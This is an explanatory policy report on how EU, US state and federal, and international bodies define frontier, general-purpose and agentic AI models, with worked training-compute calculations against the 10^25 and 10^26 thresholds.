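# How Regulators, AI Companies and Standards Bodies Define Frontier, General-Purpose and Agentic AI

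## Why definitions matter and who writes them

Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI companies use the terms "frontier", "general-purpose" and "agentic" to pick out the AI that they think needs its own rules, but the terms do not all pick out the same AI. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is among the most capable in the world and classify it as having "systemic risk", which brings the Act's strictest duties for models. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, so a language model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules but is not a "frontier model" in California.

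Real models fall in that gap. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, cites counts by the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed the lower threshold by June 2025, and probably only a handful the higher one.

Governments differ much less over what a developer must do once a law covers it than over what the law should cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine state bills, European rules and industry commitments as they stood in June 2026. All of them included four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. They differed over which companies, models and harms they covered.

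A rule for frontier models also needs a definition to work. If nobody can tell whether the rule covers a model, some companies will comply unnecessarily, others will break the law without knowing it, and the public will pay for the lawsuits. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, starts from this argument.

### The five parts of a definition

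A regulatory definition has five parts: the thing it classifies, the property measured, the threshold, the person or body that decides, and the consequences for whoever is covered. Two definitions of the same term can differ in all five.

A definition may apply to a model, a product built on a model, or a company. California's law places duties on companies but starts by classifying models according to the computing power used to train them. It then calls whoever trained a model that qualifies a "frontier developer", and separates out the developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

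Legislators care about how dangerous a model is, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, so they use the amount of computation instead. Computation is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the harm it might cause. The Institute for Law & AI warns that definitions built on layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Computation still has a practical advantage, because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

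A threshold can be fixed or change over time. The EU's underlying test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the threshold rises with each new generation. How a law combines two tests also affects which models it covers. An early version of Senate Bill 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models above 10^26 operations *or* with comparable performance. The final version covered models above 10^26 operations *and* above $100 million in training cost. Using "or" reduced the risk of missing capable models that were cheap to train, while using "and" reduced the risk of covering too many cheap models.

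Who decides whether a model meets a definition matters most when the answer is disputed. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that its model meets the test. Under Article 52, the developer may argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument or designate a model that nobody reported. In California, developers decide for themselves whether the statute covers them, and no official makes a designation. The Commission can also amend the EU's thresholds itself, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature once a year, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. A threshold written into a statute is harder to update than one set by an agency, but it is also harder to overturn in court.

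The consequences of being covered by a definition range from fines to an invitation to cooperate. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a company whose model is a "covered frontier model" may give the government early access but is not required to do anything. The breadth of a definition therefore means little unless the reader also knows what follows from being covered.

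| Part | EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | California Senate Bill 53 | US Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Model | Model, then the company that trained it | Model |
| Property | Capabilities, with training compute as a stand-in | Training compute; for the heavier duties, also revenue | Cyber capabilities |
| Line | Level with the most advanced models; a presumption applies above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | A threshold set through classified testing |
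| Who decides | The developer notifies; the Commission can overrule it or designate | The developer, by applying the statute | The Director of the National Security Agency |
| Consequence | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure it | Publish a report on each new model; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Voluntary early access for the government, for up to 30 days |

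### Training compute and what counts toward it

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the outputs, and each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total count of these operations. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Sexton likens the count to how many times the beads move on an abacus. FLOPs here measure a total rather than a speed, but the abbreviation is easy to misread. CSIS mistakenly spells it out as operations *per second*, which is how engineers rate chips.

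There are two common ways to estimate it, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both. For many large language models of the "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes out at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the model in the opening example. The other method starts from the hardware:

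C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed they reach. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would need about eight weeks to train the same model. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have passed the 10^25 threshold.

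It is harder to decide which operations to count. Developers usually begin with pre-training, one very large run on broad data that gives a model its general abilities. Everything after that is post-training, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that score well. The EU and California both count operations from post-training as well as pre-training. Under the Commission's interpretation, a model remains the same model whatever its own developer does to it after pre-training. Separate rules apply to outside companies that modify it.

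Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", is more awkward to count. The student gains much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, but it exempts the compute used to train the teacher. Compute used to generate training data for the student does count, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes data the developer discards: if a teacher writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A student can still fall well below a threshold that its teacher passed. California's definition doesn't mention distillation or machine-generated training data, so developers there have to decide for themselves whether "the original training run" covers either.

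An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and fine-tune it, so people unknown to the developer can train it further, and no single party knows how much training it has had in total. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its documentation requirements if they meet certain conditions, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

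### Models and systems

People use an AI model through a product such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface and usually filters, stored instructions and other software to the model's weights. Recital 97 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, states that a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

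Scaffolding is the part of that surrounding software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples for programming. Scaffolding can greatly extend what a model gets done without adding to its training compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) already listed scaffolding among the ways in which a model below the state of the art might still pose a systemic risk. Most products sold as "AI agents" are models with scaffolding, though the Act does not define an agent.

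The term "AI system" has something close to a shared definition, published in 2019 and since revised by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The current version describes a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs (predictions, content, recommendations or decisions) that can affect a physical or virtual environment. Systems vary in how autonomous they are and in how much they adapt after release. The definition in Article 3 of the EU's AI Act is nearly the same, word for word in places, because the EU wanted its term to match the work of international organisations, according to Recital 12.

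Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 official and technical documents to trace how definitions of AI derive from one another. The OECD took its scheme from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The international standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, refers to the OECD's work, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted its definition from both. The OECD, in turn, later revised its text partly to fit what the EU was drafting.

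The definition is very broad. It distinguishes AI from other software but does not distinguish dangerous AI from harmless AI, so a chatbot and a spam filter that learned from examples both qualify. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) includes quantum computers and even biological systems under "machine-based", provided they can compute.

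The term "model" is less settled than "AI system". Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models, and the OECD's own usage has shifted. In 2019 it described a model as a representation of the system's surroundings. By 2024 it also used the word for the component that turns inputs into outputs, which is closer to what engineers mean by a language model. Such shifts can blur the line between models and systems. California's statute defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" and takes the rest of its wording almost entirely from the OECD's definition of a *system*. A model is therefore a kind of system in California, while EU law does not treat a model by itself as a system. The difference probably has little practical effect, because California's definition of a frontier model also depends on training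 compute, and the part of a product that gets trained is the model.

The distinction between a model and the system built on it has already mattered in practice. Chinese prosecutors brought a case over AlienChat, a companion app that produced obscene material. The court held the app's developers responsible, rather than the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used in training. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, which changed the system, but the data may have remained in the model's weights.

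### Who writes the definitions, and with what force

The AI Act is binding law across the EU and also applies to foreign companies that offer their models there. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the 10^25 threshold.

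Guidelines, a code of practice and standards supplement the Act but have less legal force. The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that departs from them should expect to defend its reading of the Act. The code of practice is also voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can demonstrate compliance through the code or by other adequate means. European standards can have more legal effect. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, draft them at the Commission's request. Under the amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

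Presidential orders in the United States instruct federal agencies and do not by themselves impose duties on AI companies. Order 14409 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for new models. Such orders are easy to undo. President Biden's Order 14110 of 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for its reporting rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already started using that threshold.

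NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes guidance that companies are not required to follow. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

That leaves the states to write the binding American definitions. California was first, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. These laws are less secure than the EU's. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has asked Congress for a federal law that would override them.

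ISO and IEC, the international bodies that publish the vocabulary standard, work by consensus among national members. Nobody has to adopt their standards unless a law or contract requires it. The OECD's definition is also only a recommendation, and its influence comes from governments copying it into binding texts.

Finally, AI companies write their own definitions. Their safety frameworks describe the capabilities, such as giving real help in building a biological weapon, at which they promise to strengthen safeguards. These promises were voluntary at first, and 20 companies signed a common set, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in 2024. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, explain how they set their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and comply with what they wrote, or face civil penalties. A company can still change its thresholds if it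 publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

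## What counts as a general-purpose AI model

The EU and California both identify their most heavily regulated models in two steps. A model must first belong to a broad class, which the EU calls "general-purpose AI models" and California calls "foundation models". It must then be powerful enough to have systemic risk in the EU, or to count as a frontier model in California. If a model is outside the broad class, its developer has none of the extra duties that apply to the most heavily regulated models, however much computing power the training took.

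### The EU definition, clause by clause

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the amending law of July 2026 did not change the wording, which dates from 2024.

The definition first mentions training "with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". A self-supervised model learns from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text. The words "including where" introduce this clause, so self-supervision is typical but not required. A model trained another way would still count as general-purpose if it had the same abilities.

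The definition's core requirements are that a model show "significant generality" and be able to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Both depend on what the model can do, whatever its developer built it for, so a company can't escape the definition by marketing a general model for one purpose. Because the model must perform the tasks competently, one that attempts everything but does it badly doesn't qualify. The article sets no number of tasks for a "wide" range and no rule for when two tasks are "distinct", so translating from French and translating from German could count as one task or two.

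It doesn't matter whether the developer releases the model as a download, as a physical copy or through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use it). Other developers must also be able to build the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". This condition probably excludes few models, since a model that can do many tasks will usually fit into many products.

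The last clause excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2 adds two wider exclusions, one for models that exist solely for scientific research and another for research, testing and development before release, except tests in real-world conditions. The exclusions for unreleased models end when the developer first supplies the model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free.

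Some companies may never release a finished model and use it only internally. Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts purely internal use if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which always remain subject to their duties. The exemption for unreleased models is also in tension with the guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, and it may expect a developer to report a model before training ends if the developer can foresee that it will pass the systemic-risk threshold. A developer may therefore have to report a model that the definition does not seem to cover yet.

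Article 3(66) separately defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that is built on a general-purpose model and has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes", both when people use it directly and when developers integrate it into other systems. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject qualifies, but a tool that uses the same model only to summarise insurance claims probably doesn't. The underlying model is still general-purpose, and the model's developer keeps the duties that come with that.

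### The Commission's working test

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video. The Commission uses these two features, which developers can check, because it decided that it could not list every ability a general-purpose model should have.

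The compute figure comes from Recital 98, under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission considers 10^23 FLOP typical for a model of that size. By the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, training a model with one billion parameters (P) on about 17 trillion tokens (D) takes 10^23 FLOP (C). The draft threshold was 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that its smallest example models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

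The new threshold still covered many models. Epoch AI had found at least 201 that used this much compute and another 126 that possibly did, according to The Stack's July 2025 news report *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. By comparison, about 30 were above the systemic-risk threshold.

The second part of the test exists because models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thinks no other kind of output gives models such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators usually do fewer things, but includes them because they can produce varied content.

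The test is only indicative. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out that a model can pass it and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, or fail it and still be broad enough to count. The guidelines give nine examples of models outside the definition. According to the Commission, six of them, including a music generator and a model that sharpens images, pass the test and are excluded only because they are narrow. The Commission presumably meant to choose hard cases, but the image sharpener is an odd example because it starts from an image, and the test mentions only images made from text.

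Disputed cases therefore depend on the vague wording of Article 3(63). *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to measure generality directly. A paper on the framework, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, describes four domains: attention; comprehension and expression; forming concepts, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Evaluators would score a model in each domain using test questions rated by how much of each ability they demand, and combine the scores into a single measure of generality. Someone would still have to decide what score is high enough for a model to count as general-purpose. The study does not represent the Commission's position, though the Commission has said it may use benchmarks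 for this purpose in future.

The 2025 test still applies for now. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026, includes no revised version. Developers already need to know whether their models count as general-purpose, because the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of such models on August 24, 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

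### Foundation models, generative AI and general AI

The State of California defines a foundation model by three conditions, all of which a model must meet:

- "trained on a broad data set"
- "designed for generality of output"
- "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks"

California's first condition requires broad training data, which the EU does not. The second depends on what the developer intended, while the EU definition depends on what the model can do. A company that trained a huge model for one purpose and found that it could do much else might argue in California that it had not designed the model for generality. The third condition includes what a model could do after further training, so a model that has only been pre-trained can qualify more easily in California than in the EU, where it must perform its tasks competently.

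California sets no minimum size for a foundation model, but the label has few consequences by itself. The law encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. Each year, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "foundation model".

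NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) defines an AI system but has no separate category for general-purpose AI. Its supplement, the *Generative AI Profile* (2024), covers generative AI, which it defines as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content such as text, images or audio. This definition includes a music generator that the EU would consider too narrow to be general-purpose, but excludes a model that performs many kinds of prediction and generates no content. The wording comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked. The profile also takes from that order a definition of "dual-use foundation models", which must have at least tens of billions of parameters.

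Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* as more specific guidance to go with NIST's framework. It groups general-purpose, foundation, generative and frontier models under one term, "GPAI/foundation models". That is reasonable for voluntary advice, because a developer who isn't sure which term fits can follow the advice anyway, but a law with fines attached needs to define more precisely which models it covers.

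ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, distinguishes general AI, which "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance", from narrow AI, which focuses on defined tasks to solve a specific problem. "Satisfactory" serves much the same purpose as the EU's "competently", but the standard classifies systems, not models, and doesn't mention training data or reuse in other products. It also calls general AI "artificial general intelligence". Many people use that term only for AI that can do everything a human can, so they might deny that an ordinary chatbot is general AI, even though it fits the standard's definition. ISO and IEC have since extended the standard to cover generative AI.

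### How twenty jurisdictions define the class

The EU's approach is unusual. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. None of them hosts a frontier developer. The researchers compared legal definitions against six dimensions of general-purpose AI:

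1. large scale, in parameters or training compute
2. the ability to perform a variety of tasks
3. training on vast amounts of unlabelled data
4. use as a foundation for other AI systems
5. advanced performance
6. potentially high impact, because of market reach and risk

They read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills in full, and coded each definition by the dimensions it mentioned and how it determined which models it covered. They included definitions of narrower classes, such as generative AI, but excluded documents that used a term such as "foundation model" without defining it.

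Of the 101 documents in the study, 42 contained a total of 52 definitions. Seventeen jurisdictions had at least one definition, while Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none. Of the study's six dimensions, training on unlabelled data was the most common, appearing in 22 definitions. Just over two thirds of the definitions did not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what "general-purpose" ordinarily means. Eighteen mentioned none of the six dimensions because they defined generative AI by the content it produces.

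In fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions, a developer can only compare its model with a written description or a list of content types. The EU and South Korea also use capability triggers and let an authority designate models. Only the EU separates general-purpose models from general-purpose systems in binding law. Elsewhere, it is often unclear whether a rule applies to whoever trains a model or to whoever builds a product on it.

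Schwab and colleagues also found that definitions were less common in binding instruments, where they matter more. Only five of the twenty binding instruments defined general-purpose AI or something similar, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. The lack of a definition is not always a defect. For example, a binding Brazilian election rule for people who distribute synthetic campaign material can work without specifying which models are general-purpose.

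Only the EU's definitions covered all six dimensions, with Australia next at five. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because they drew the dimensions in part from the AI Act. The EU's score also combines five definitions. By itself, Article 3(63) does not cover advanced performance or high impact, which belong to the Act's systemic-risk tier. The researchers did not choose the jurisdictions at random, so the proportions do not describe the rest of the world.

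### Four test cases

The table applies the main definitions to four models. The first three each took 10^24 FLOP to train. The fourth, a chatbot, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The results for the chess model and the transcriber under the EU definition come from the Commission's examples, and the rest are interpretations of the definitions.

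| Model | EU: general-purpose AI model | California: foundation model | NIST: generative AI | ISO/IEC 22989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chess model | No; generates no language, images or video | No | Probably not | Narrow |
| Protein-structure model | Probably not | Probably not | Arguable | Narrow |
| Speech transcriber | No; passes the compute and language test but is too narrow | No; designed for one kind of output | Arguable | Narrow |
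| Small general chatbot | Only if it is competent at a wide range of tasks | Yes | Yes | General, if it performs satisfactorily |

The chess model is the easiest to classify. Even if it wrote out its moves as text, which might count as generating language, it would still be too narrow to be a general-purpose model.

The Commission's closest example to a protein model is a model of weather patterns or physical systems, which it considers outside the definition because such a model generates none of the listed outputs and does only a few things. A model that only predicts protein shapes looks much the same. A harder case would be a model that is trained on many kinds of biological data and that laboratories could adapt to dozens of tasks. It would fail the Commission's test because it produces no language, images or video. But Article 3(63) does not limit "distinct tasks" to those kinds of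 output, so the model might qualify as an exception. It might also be a foundation model under California law, depending on whether data from a single science is "broad".

The EU's own texts conflict on how to classify the chatbot. Under Recital 98 it should count as general, because it has more than a billion parameters and was trained on a great deal of data, but it falls below the threshold in the guidelines and so qualifies only "exceptionally". Such exceptions will become common as distillation and better training methods make small models more capable, unless the Commission lowers the threshold or changes the test.

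### Why a general-purpose model need not be a frontier model

"General-purpose" describes how many kinds of task a model can do, and "frontier" describes how good it is compared with other models of its time. A model can remain general-purpose for as long as anyone uses it, but it is no longer a frontier model once better models overtake it. The small chatbot is general-purpose if it is competent enough, even though it is far from the frontier.

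Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a frontier model could in principle be too narrow to be general-purpose, but in the same footnote they describe frontier models as a subset of general-purpose models. Both statements can be true because they fit different senses of "frontier".

In California, a specialised model cannot be a frontier model, because only foundation models qualify. A chess model trained with 10^27 operations would therefore not count. Likewise, in the EU, only a general-purpose model can be classed as having systemic risk. A specialised model can be a frontier model in the looser sense of "at or near the state of the art", as the best protein-structure model in the world is in its field. Executive Order 14409 may come closer to this sense, because a specialised hacking model could have the cyber capabilities on which designation depends.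 South Korea's definitions cover scale, training data, advanced performance and impact but, according to the coding by Schwab and colleagues, not the variety of tasks.

A developer can't easily make a frontier model narrow by fine-tuning it. If a company trains a broad model and then fine-tunes it for hacking, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and it can probably still do most of what it could before. A narrow frontier model would more likely be one trained from the start on specialised data, such as genetic sequences. California's law lists expert-level help with biological weapons among its catastrophic risks, but it would not cover such a model, whatever its size, unless the model met all three conditions for a foundation model.

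## Defining the frontier by training compute

Four laws now use training compute to identify the most powerful general-purpose models. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. Crossing the threshold has a different legal effect in the EU than in the three states, and the rules for counting operations also differ.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

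Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", the Act's test for systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. To rebut this presumption, the developer must show that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

The American threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order told the Department of Commerce to define which models companies had to report on. Until then, it set interim thresholds of 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. A DNA model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data would have exceeded the biological threshold, at 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Companies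 with models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the weights against theft, and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release the models.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Department of Commerce had issued a final rule. California, New York and Illinois kept the general threshold but not the biological one. No model on the market had reached 10^26 when the Biden administration chose it, and the number has no strong technical basis, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank.

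California defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities. An earlier version of Senate Bill 53 also covered foundation models below that threshold. Legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a more complicated definition. A model above 10^26 operations counted as a frontier model only if the computing power also cost more than $100 million. Another clause covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model, with a cost threshold of $5 million according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. In March 2026, New York dropped the cost test and the distillation clause and adopted California's wording, the Center for Data Innovation reports.

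If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, $100 million buys about 9 × 10^25 operations. On those assumptions, the cost test made little difference, because nearly every model above the compute threshold would also have passed it. If the rental price halved, $100 million would buy almost 1.8 × 10^26 operations, and the cost test would have started to exempt some models above the compute threshold. The distillation clause mattered more. At the original price, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the compute threshold. A distilled model trained with that little compute is now outside New York's definition, however much it learned from its teacher model.

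Illinois's Senate Bill 315 and the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, use the same threshold as California. All three state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
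|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | In force |
| Executive Order 14110, general | 10^26 | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, biological sequences | 10^23 | Same reports | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | The model is a frontier model, and its developer must publish a report on it; large developers also need a safety framework | In force |
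| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | The model is a frontier model, with similar duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois Senate Bill 315 | 10^26 | The model is a frontier model, with similar duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Would add a federal definition of a frontier model | Discussion draft |

### A model between the two thresholds

Consider a language model with 200 billion active parameters that its developer trains on 50 trillion tokens. The active parameters are the ones the model uses on any given token. In many large models, each token passes through only part of the network, so the total number of parameters is much higher than the active number. The usual approximation gives

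C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, which takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations.

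The result is six times the EU threshold and 60% of the American one. The developer has to notify the European Commission and is subject to the systemic-risk duties unless it wins an exception. Under California law, the same model isn't a frontier model. The developer would have to train a model of the same size on more than 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

A developer that put the total number of parameters into the formula would get the wrong answer. If this model had 1.2 trillion total parameters, the formula would give 3.6 × 10^26, well above the American threshold.

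The American laws also count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU counts only floating-point operations. This makes little difference at present, because developers train large models almost entirely in floating-point arithmetic. Precision may matter more, because an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although chips usually do 8-bit operations twice as fast. Nvidia's new Rubin chips do them 4.4 times as fast, according to Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*. A developer that switches to lower precision can therefore reach a threshold sooner for the same money.

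### Which operations count

The 6 × 10^25 in the example covers only pre-training. California also counts the compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts compute used to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as through pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Order 14110 did not specify whether compute used after pre-training counted.

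Reinforcement learning could take the example model over the American threshold. The model generates many attempts at a task, software or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes six. If the model generates 50 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on half of them, generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^25 operations and training on them takes 3 × 10^25. This raises the model's total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model under California law.

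That result depends on counting the attempts, because the total without them is 9 × 10^25, below the threshold. California's statute includes computing for reinforcement learning. The natural reading covers the attempts as well as the training, but the text isn't explicit about this.

California's total also includes the compute used to train earlier versions of a model. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a first version, another 3 × 10^25 to improve it into a second, and 2 × 10^25 more to produce a third. The third version's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model even though no single stage reached the threshold. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are both likely extending the pre-training of existing models in this way.

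California's earlier, vetoed bill treated fine-tuning separately. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, from 2027 a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have been covered only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and passed a separate compute threshold set by a state agency. This approach is easier for companies that fine-tune someone else's model, because they don't need to know how much compute went into the original. Keeping a running total of compute across the original training and fine-tuning makes it harder to avoid the law by splitting training into stages.

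Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. If a teacher model with a trillion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens for a student model with 100 billion, training the student on them takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, but generating them takes another 2 × 10^25. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the data unless the data is publicly accessible, so the student's total is 2.6 × 10^25, and regulators presume that it has systemic risk. If someone had published the same data, the student would be below the threshold with the same abilities. The exception exists for a practical reason, because a developer that downloads a public dataset may not know how much compute went into it, but it does not reflect how dangerous the student is.

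Training the teacher takes even more compute. A teacher of this size trained on 50 trillion tokens would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations. If regulators added that to the student's total, the student would be above every threshold in force. The Commission leaves it out, and California's statute doesn't mention it. The reason for leaving it out is that one large training run can produce dozens of small students, most much weaker than the teacher, and they would all count as frontier models if the teacher's compute were included.

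| Case | Narrower count | Broader count | Threshold between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model with reinforcement learning, without and with the attempts | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | American |
| Third version of a model, its first training run alone or all stages | 6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | American |
| Student, without and with the generation of its training data | 6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 | EU |
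| Student with its generated data, without and with the teacher's own training | 2.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 | American |

### How many models are above each threshold

By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted at least 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the number can only have grown since. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The center also cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will be above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

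Any count for December 2026 is an estimate, because the leading developers usually keep their training compute secret, and outsiders' estimates can be far off. In early 2025 Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, after he published an article on its new Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Mollick's note on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company told him that the model would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 an hour for an H100, that much money buys somewhere between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

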